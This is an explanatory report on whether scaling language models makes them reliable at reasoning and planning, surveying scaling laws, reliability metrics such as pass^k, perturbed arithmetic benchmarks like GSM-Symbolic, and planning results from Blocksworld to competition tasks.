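# Does scaling make language models reliable at reasoning and planning?

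## What scaling means and how reasoning is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Scaling a model means using more computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in training, or letting the model compute for longer when it answers. LLMs have become much more capable as developers have scaled them, and many people expect further scaling to remove the remaining errors. On this view, a model that solves a kind of reasoning problem some of the time would, with enough further scaling, solve it practically every time.

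The claim needs testing because models that succeed at very hard tasks can also make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, among the recent achievements of LLMs, but notes that the same models can still fail at tasks people consider simple or routine. Such a failure could mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability but does not always use it. A single accuracy figure does not show which is true.

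### From predicting text to reasoning models

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

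Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the true next token. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise, called the loss, as the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the model gave it a probability of one tenth.

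A pretrained model continues text, whether or not the continuation is a useful answer. Developers therefore train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics, the score can simply be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A reasoning model is an LLM trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

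Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. It increases when the model writes out longer reasoning, or when it generates several answers to the same question and the most common one is chosen. Developers can scale pretraining, reinforcement learning or test-time compute, and researchers disagree about which of these produced the recent gains.

### The scaling law

The best-known regularity in the field concerns pretraining alone. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted power laws to the loss of models of different sizes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and fitted the form that is still the most popular:

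L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable: many sentences can go on in several ways.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters. A sets its size and α how fast it shrinks as N grows.
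- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, with B and β in the same roles.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model only by using less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion as computing power increases. The 2020 work had recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

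Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants after reconstructing 240 of the data points from a published graph and finding that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their law, these constants give a loss of about 1.97. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the computation, lowers the predicted loss to about 1.89. The total changes little because most of it is E, which scaling cannot reduce, but the rest falls by more than half, from 0.16 to 0.07.

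Extrapolation is less reliable than the simple formula suggests. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other curves that fit four sets of real training runs at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. Far beyond the observed range, those curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

### Why a lower loss does not say which tasks become reliable

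Scaling could make models much more reliable on long problems, because a small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly raise the chance of getting every step right. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and errors occur independently. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all 50 right about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 95% of the time. But this argument assumes that scaling reduces errors on the steps this problem uses. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall without those errors becoming less frequent.

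Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point out that any one task is a "tiny slice" of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while average performance changes smoothly. They compare this to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. In a hypothetical case where the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in 100,000, a model that went from giving them a probability of 1% to giving them 99% would lower its average loss by only about 0.00005. The loss curve would therefore look almost the same whether or not the model learned addition.

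Scoring is another reason a lower loss may not raise a test score. If the probability of the right answer rises from 5% to 30% while one wrong answer stays at 40%, the loss falls, but a test that takes the most likely answer still marks the model wrong. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) describes this effect, in which accuracy can stay at chance level until the loss falls to some threshold.

The loss is still informative. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that average accuracy over five language tasks followed the loss along a single curve, regardless of the model's size or how its training data had been stretched. Single tasks are less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, accuracy jumped, fluctuated,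 showed no trend or fell as the loss improved. The two findings are compatible because irregularities in single tasks can cancel out in an average. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, similarly note that loss curves show how much a model improves but not which skills it gains or when. They did find that simple skills appear in a similar order across models of up to 13 billion parameters, so the process may be more regular than the loss reveals. However, reaching a given accuracy on a skill doesn't mean that a model uses it reliably.

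### How to build a test of easy reasoning

Reliability therefore has to be measured task by task. Easy tasks are useful for this because the difficulty of the question can't explain a failure. *Humanity's First Exam* is a recent test of this kind. Kelly and colleagues started with social media posts showing mistakes by leading models, sorted the mistakes by skill, such as counting objects or following a rule, and wrote new questions that each test one skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

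At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Hard tests use similar filters. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). Filtering keeps a test from being trivial, but the error rate on questions chosen because models fail them does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

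Kelly and colleagues used a human baseline as evidence that their questions are easy. Four people who had not worked on a question each answered it with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or AI, and the researchers kept it only if at least three of them were right. People answered only the original question, not the altered versions described below, and each person answered once. The baseline therefore measures how many people get a question right, but not how often one person would do so in four tries.

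Bad questions are a bigger problem here than on hard tests. An audit removed 115 of the 251 groups of questions that had passed the human check, for reasons that included ambiguous wording and faulty reference answers. If a model scores 97% and one reference answer in a hundred is wrong, a third of the model's apparent errors may come from those wrong answers.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model can do well on a contaminated reasoning test by remembering answers rather than reasoning. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 programming problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* because their models had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to problems from many sources. New questions can also enter training data once they are published,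 so Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private.

A perturbation test changes details of a problem that should not affect how it is solved, such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and checks whether accuracy holds. Obfuscation is a harsher version that replaces meaningful names with random strings while keeping the logical structure. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on familiar wording, provided the altered problem is no harder in itself. A change can easily make the problem harder, for example by replacing small numbers with large ones.

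Repeated trials produce thousands of answers, so a program usually marks them. Chen and colleagues ran each piece of generated code against unit tests, short checks that it returns the right output for given inputs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents, models that act over many steps with tools, on customer service tasks. A program compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of a conversation with the one correct final state, and checks that the customer received the necessary information. A second LLM often judges free-form answers, and its mistakes affect the score.

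### One attempt, any attempt, every attempt

Three measures summarise repeated trials. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts, and it measures what a model can do. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the share solved on all k attempts, to measure reliability.

Which measure matters depends on the use. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting someone who knows the unit tests choose the best of k programs. That is reasonable for a programmer who can run the tests and discard the programs that fail. It is less reasonable for an agent that handles flight bookings, because a customer whose flight it cancels by mistake can't choose a better attempt.

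Evaluators usually run each task n times, with n at least k, and count the c successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a, the estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

With five successes in six runs, pass@4 is 1, because any four of the runs include a success. pass^4 is one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs avoid the failure. The score is the average over tasks. The formulas apply only if attempts are interchangeable, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this holds only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones.

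Two models can have the same pass@1 but fail in different ways. For example, one might have a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each attempt, while another might always answer the same 97% of questions correctly and always get the other 3% wrong.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 97% of the time on every question | 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 4.8% |
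| Always right on 97% of questions, always wrong on 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The 88.5% is 0.97 to the fourth power. Any model with a pass@1 of 97% must have a pass^4 between 88.5% and 97%, depending on how its errors are spread across questions. If the erratic model answers three times and goes with the majority, it is right 99.7% of the time, so extra test-time compute removes most of its errors. The stubborn model gains nothing from repetition, but its users can avoid the questions it gets wrong if they can identify them.

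Kelly and colleagues combine repetition with perturbation because repeating an identical question will not reveal a weakness that depends on wording. They group an original question with three variants and count the family as solved only if the model succeeds on all four attempts at each version. The erratic model would succeed on all sixteen attempts 61% of the time.

### Four things people call reasoning

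Arguments about whether LLMs reason often conflate correct answers, correct steps, transfer to new problems, and consistency. The claim that scaling makes models reliable is mainly about giving correct answers consistently, while many objections to it concern steps or transfer.

Most tests check only the final answer, which a model may have remembered or reached by luck. Checking the steps means reading the working to see whether each line follows from the ones before. A model can reach the correct answer through faulty steps if its errors cancel, or give a wrong answer after sound working because it made a copying mistake at the end. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own scoring, since an agent that processes a return without the customer's confirmation breaks the shop's rules but can still leave the database in the correct state.

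Transfer is success on problems unlike those in the training data. Fresh questions and perturbations give some evidence of it, though a reworded puzzle is still close to the original, and outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Consistency means getting the same result every time a question is asked, even with harmless variations. A model that is consistently wrong gets no credit under pass^k. A model can also have either consistency or transfer without the other. A pocket calculator is consistent but cannot take on a new kind of problem. A good mathematician can, despite occasionally dropping a minus sign.

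## Word problems with changed names, numbers and irrelevant facts

School arithmetic is a natural test of reliable reasoning because the problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The standard collection, GSM8K, has 1,319 test questions. By 2024 the strongest models answered about 95% of them correctly, but the questions had long been public, so contamination could explain part of the score. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and measured whether accuracy held when the names and numbers changed.

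### One template, fifty questions

A template is a word problem with blanks and rules for filling them. In an example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew. The solver is given the numbers of building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, plus the total number of toys after she buys a tube of bouncy balls, and must find how many balls came in the tube. The solution is always the total minus the other three numbers. The last two columns below show illustrative variants that follow the template's rules.

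| Blank | Original | Allowed values | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | a list of names | Maria | Hannah |
| Relative | nephew | nephew, cousin, brother | cousin | brother |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 40 | 73 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 25 | 58 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 12 | 36 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 177 | 290 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 100 | 123 |

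A harder version, GSM-NoOp (for "no operation"), adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one published example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change the total of 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted them and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 variants from each template, which gave them 50 test papers of 100 questions each. They tested 25 models: 21 open ones with up to 27 billion parameters, and four from OpenAI, including the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

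| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied from one version of the test to another, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more than either change. In a follow-up test, the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark. Some models did not improve, but others improved considerably, including some that were weaker on the ordinary questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that LLMs cannot reason logically and instead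 try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

### How much of this was chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that scores should vary between test papers. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently, its number of correct answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100·p·(1 − p)). For Gemma2-9b-it, with p = 0.791, the formula gives 4.1 points, while the observed standard deviation was 3.0. For GPT-4o, it gives 2.2, while the observed value was 1.9. The observed spread is smaller because templates differ in difficulty, and a template that a model always solves adds no spread.

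A model with a 79% success rate would show this much variation between 100-question tests by chance, so the variation is not a separate sign of fragility. But a model that fails about one in five school problems is unreliable however its failures are distributed.

The average drop is also less certain than it looks, because the comparison uses a single set of 100 original questions. Gemma2-9b-it answered 87 of them correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92% for its true accuracy. That range barely includes its average on the variants. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better.

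One of the three significant drops and the only significant gain may come from copying errors in the published table. It gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b exactly the same variant scores as their instruction-tuned versions, although the paired models differ on the original questions. Ivanova and colleagues did find some evidence of a real decline across seven model families taken together, with one-sided p-values of 0.023 using the largest model in each family and 0.039 using the smallest.

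In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argue that a reasoner who has understood a problem should solve it every time, even if a name is changed. They showed that Gemma2-9B sometimes failed a renamed question after solving the original. This is good evidence that the model is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the model was matching patterns, since a careless person who understood the problem could make the same mistakes.

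### Larger numbers

The table of Sophie's toys suggests another possible explanation, which is that the new questions have harder arithmetic. The original answer is 14, but the template allows only answers from 85 to 200, so it always produces a harder sum than the original. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models correctly added numbers of various lengths, then estimated each model's chance of getting all three operations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that fit the original. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B, the gap was only 0.8 points.

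Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem and judged it minor. When they checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions, 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the variants. Even compounded over several steps, this difference would explain only part of the model's eight-point fall.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models and fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 models' performance changed significantly between the originals and the variants. The variants had larger numbers overall, and when the analysis accounted for number size, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests weak arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b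 and Mathstral were largely unaffected by number size and dropped only with the original style of prompt, so Długosz and colleagues attribute these two models' drops to learned patterns.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that models were no more robust on GSM-Symbolic when they wrote programs to do the calculations, which suggests that arithmetic is not their main weakness. One likely reason the programs didn't help is that a computer will carry out the wrong calculation if the model has misread the problem.

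Writing new questions avoids the trouble with templates. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used new questions that matched GSM8K on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to drop further, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. The leading models showed little sign of this, so although contamination raised some models' scores, it explained little of the best ones.

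### Would the irrelevant remarks mislead people too?

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on the NoOp questions, which contain irrelevant remarks. Neither chance nor larger numbers can explain this drop. It is still disputed whether the models were wrong to use the remarks. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a pupil who reads that five kiwis were undersized might reasonably wonder whether to count them.

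*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original NoOp questions were not public, so the re-test used 945 new ones with remarks written by Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then classified the remarks and kept only the 117 it rated as truly irrelevant. For example, it kept a remark about a bulk discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase, but rejected one saying that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been reclassified as two-pointers. On those 117 questions, the models scored at most two points lower than without the remarks, a difference that chance could explain.

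This is a serious objection to the original conclusion, especially as GPT-4o was in both experiments. But a model chose which remarks counted as irrelevant, and remarks that one model can recognise as irrelevant are probably easy for other models to ignore. When Opus 4.6 did the same sorting, it kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, though the drops in accuracy were negligible with either selection. Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiment nor the re-test included human participants, so nobody knows how much people's accuracy would drop.

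Some of the original errors are also hard to explain as reasonable interpretations of the problem. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is last year's price.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem that avoids several of these difficulties. Models are told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. The four variations of this "Alice in Wonderland" problem differ only in the numbers, none above seven, and in whether brothers or sisters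 are mentioned first. Every model answered each variation at least 30 times with each type of prompt, so chance alone could not produce a large difference between variations.

Most models were right less than 40% of the time, and several were never right. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did best, averaging 59%, 51% and 48%, but their accuracy differed greatly between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. With 60 attempts at each version, the standard error is at most about 6.5 points.

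Control questions kept the same family but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original question mostly answered these correctly, so they could read the text, add small numbers and identify Alice as a girl. On the variations that were hard for models, the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote over repeated answers would not have helped.

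Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, solved the original almost every time but did badly on a similar problem involving both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination and showed that it could produce this pattern. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most variations of that problem, but it still failed the version with Bob. The experiment does not show what was in Claude's training data.

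Reasoning models did much better, though many were still inconsistent. To limit contamination, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on newer problems, including one that replaces siblings with male and female friends and states that they are all friends with each other. Across three such problems, most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters averaged between 30% and 60%, while the largest conventional LLMs stayed below 20%. DeepSeek-R1 far outperformed DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, so further training for reasoning improved performance without a larger network.

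DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics questions, but still averaged only 59% on the friends problem, with large swings between variations. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and varied little, but their training data is secret, so contamination remains possible. The newest closed model the study lists is o3-mini, from January 2025. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their variations are not very diverse. Tests on a few closely related puzzles can prove that a model has a weakness, but not how many it has.

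### Errors in the answer key

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answer keys and flawed questions in 15 widely used tests. In one arithmetic question, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the solver must say how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. A GSM8K question starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.

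Researchers gave each question to several LLMs and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, aiming for "platinum" tests on which a perfect score is possible. This method misses a bad question if every model gives the answer in the key. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected one. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors had come from the test. On SVAMP, a simpler arithmetic test, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3.

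Models still made genuine errors on the 274 GSM8K questions left after the cleaning: DeepSeek-R1 made one, GPT-4o's November 2024 version seven and Mistral Small 19. Some errors followed a pattern. When asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 pupils, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737 but then rounded up to 738, as if there had been a remainder. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Developers who treat a test as finished at 95% and blame the remaining errors on bad questions would miss errors like this.

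### Models of 2026

On school arithmetic, the drops have mostly disappeared in stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) took the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic and added irrelevant context, rephrased the text or changed its format. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when irrelevant context was added, and the stronger models largely handled new wording and formats. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found a similar divide among 34 models on reworded mathematics problems. Smaller models lost 9 to 11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

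Models still lose accuracy when the problems are harder and the changes more severe. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, a competition for American high-school students. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had lost almost no accuracy when clearly irrelevant remarks were added to school problems. All the models did fairly well when the changes only substituted words. The open-weight models did badly when a transformation distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually, and some scored zero. Such changes can also make a problem harder for people to read, so these drops are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than a failure after a change of name would be.

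Milder changes can still make leading models fail on olympiad problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists cases in which frontier models lost accuracy after its organisers renamed variables, rephrased the question or inserted irrelevant information. These examples were selected for a competition that needs failures for its entrants to study, so they do not show how often models fail.

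## Planning: from Blocksworld to competition problems

A planning problem asks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Tests of word problems usually score only the final number, but a program can check every action in a plan, and one illegal action makes the whole plan invalid. For several years, results on planning problems were some of the strongest evidence that LLMs could not reason. In the largest recent comparison, the best model solved about as many competition-style problems as specialised software, but still failed on about a third of them.

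### A puzzle with three blocks

A planning task has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The initial state lists the facts true at the start, and the goal lists the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action happens and the goal holds at the end.

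Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of facts and actions that exist, and another describes the particular task. For example, `(on c a)` means that block C is on block A. The precondition for lifting block x off block y is `(and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))`.

These examples come from Blocksworld, the best-known domain, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. A block is clear if it has nothing on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The domain has four actions:

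| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x | all the preconditions |
| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | the precondition |
| Stack x on y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | both preconditions |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear | all the preconditions |

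Suppose that C is on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six steps:

| Step | Action | Stacks afterwards, bottom to top | The same action in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | A; B (C in hand) | Feast c from a |
| 2 | Put down C | A; B; C | Succumb c |
| 3 | Pick up B | A; C (B in hand) | Attack b |
| 4 | Stack B on C | A; C–B | Overcome b from c |
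| 5 | Pick up A | C–B (A in hand) | Attack a |
| 6 | Stack A on B | C–B–A | Overcome a from b |

Finishing either half of the goal first gets in the way of the other. To put A on B first, the hand moves C to the table and stacks A on B, but then A has to come off again before B can go onto C. Putting B on C first takes only two steps, but it leaves A at the bottom of a three-block tower, and freeing A means taking B off C. Either way, the plan takes ten steps instead of six. The six-step plan starts on one half of the goal by clearing A, completes the other half by putting B on C, and then puts A on B. Planning researchers call this example the Sussman anomaly.

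The last column uses the vocabulary of "Mystery Blocksworld", which replaces the usual words with misleading ones. A clear block becomes a "province", a block on the table becomes a "planet", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The goal is now that a craves b and b craves c. A harsher version uses random strings, so "unstack" becomes "wio5amhq7814n006". A classical planner does equally well on all three versions because it treats names as arbitrary labels.

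### Early failures

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains about 26,250 prompts based on Blocksworld and a delivery domain called Logistics, including obfuscated versions of both. Some prompts test whether a model can produce any valid plan, others whether it can find an optimal one, and the rest test related skills, such as checking a plan or revising it after an unexpected change. Software generates the problems and checks the answers, so researchers don't have to judge the plans themselves.

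A sample answer from GPT-4 shows the difference between a valid plan and the shortest one. The task was to put an orange block on a red one, with a yellow block in the way. GPT-4 moved the yellow block, unnecessarily took the red block off a blue one, and then stacked the orange block on the red one. The plan was valid but took six steps when four would have been enough.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that on average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Newer models did better on Blocksworld but much worse when the names were changed. With no solved example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 tasks with three to five blocks in the ordinary wording, and none in the renamed Mystery wording.

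Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that LLMs retrieve something similar to plans in their training data instead of working plans out. Their theoretical reason was that an LLM takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, whereas a real search takes longer on harder problems. They argued that having the model write out intermediate steps doesn't answer this objection, because it changes the question the model receives.

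Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that LLMs cannot reliably check their own answers. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours, GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. Kambhampati and colleagues thought other researchers had overestimated LLMs' planning ability, partly by confusing knowledge about planning with executable plans. For example, an LLM can write a sensible outline for a wedding, but nobody tests whether each step is possible when its turn comes.

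"LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks" proposes a system in which an LLM suggests a plan, external programs check it, and the LLM uses their criticisms to try again. Any plan that passes is valid if the checkers are correct, but the LLM may never suggest one that passes.

### What o1 changed

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview within a week of its release. ("LRM" is their term for a reasoning model.) o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld tasks, while the best conventional LLM, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On the Mystery version, where no earlier model had reached 5%, o1-preview solved 52.8%. On the version with random strings, it solved 37.3%.

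These results weaken the claim that LLMs only retrieve plans, since a model is unlikely to have seen plans written in newly generated strings. They also weaken the argument from constant time per token, because a reasoning model can write more tokens when a problem is harder. But o1-preview lost more than half its accuracy when only the names changed, so familiar words were helping it. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery problems even when the prompt explained the disguised words and suggested translating them back into blocks.

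o1-preview did worse on longer tasks. It solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved had plans shorter than 28 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a cap on its reasoning tokens had lowered this score. The model cost $42.12 per 100 tasks, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every task in the 600-task sets, taking about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer.

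A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), treated reasoning models as much better but still fallible sources of plans for the LLM-Modulo framework. The argument for an external checker therefore still held, but it no longer relied on the claim that the model could not plan at all.

### 360 new competition tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, which reduces the risk of contamination. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard tasks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

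Each model received the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, such as a code interpreter or a planner. VAL, a standard plan validator, then checked every action. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues gave three classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. These were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

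The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. "Best planner" is the highest score among the three planners in that domain.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Best planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 31 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
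| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 34 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 22 | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 38 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
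| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **253** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

DecStar solved 227 tasks and LAMA 204. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 and DeepSeek-R1 157. GPT-4.1 solved 20, and none after obfuscation, while GPT-3.5 solved no tasks. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training for reasoning.

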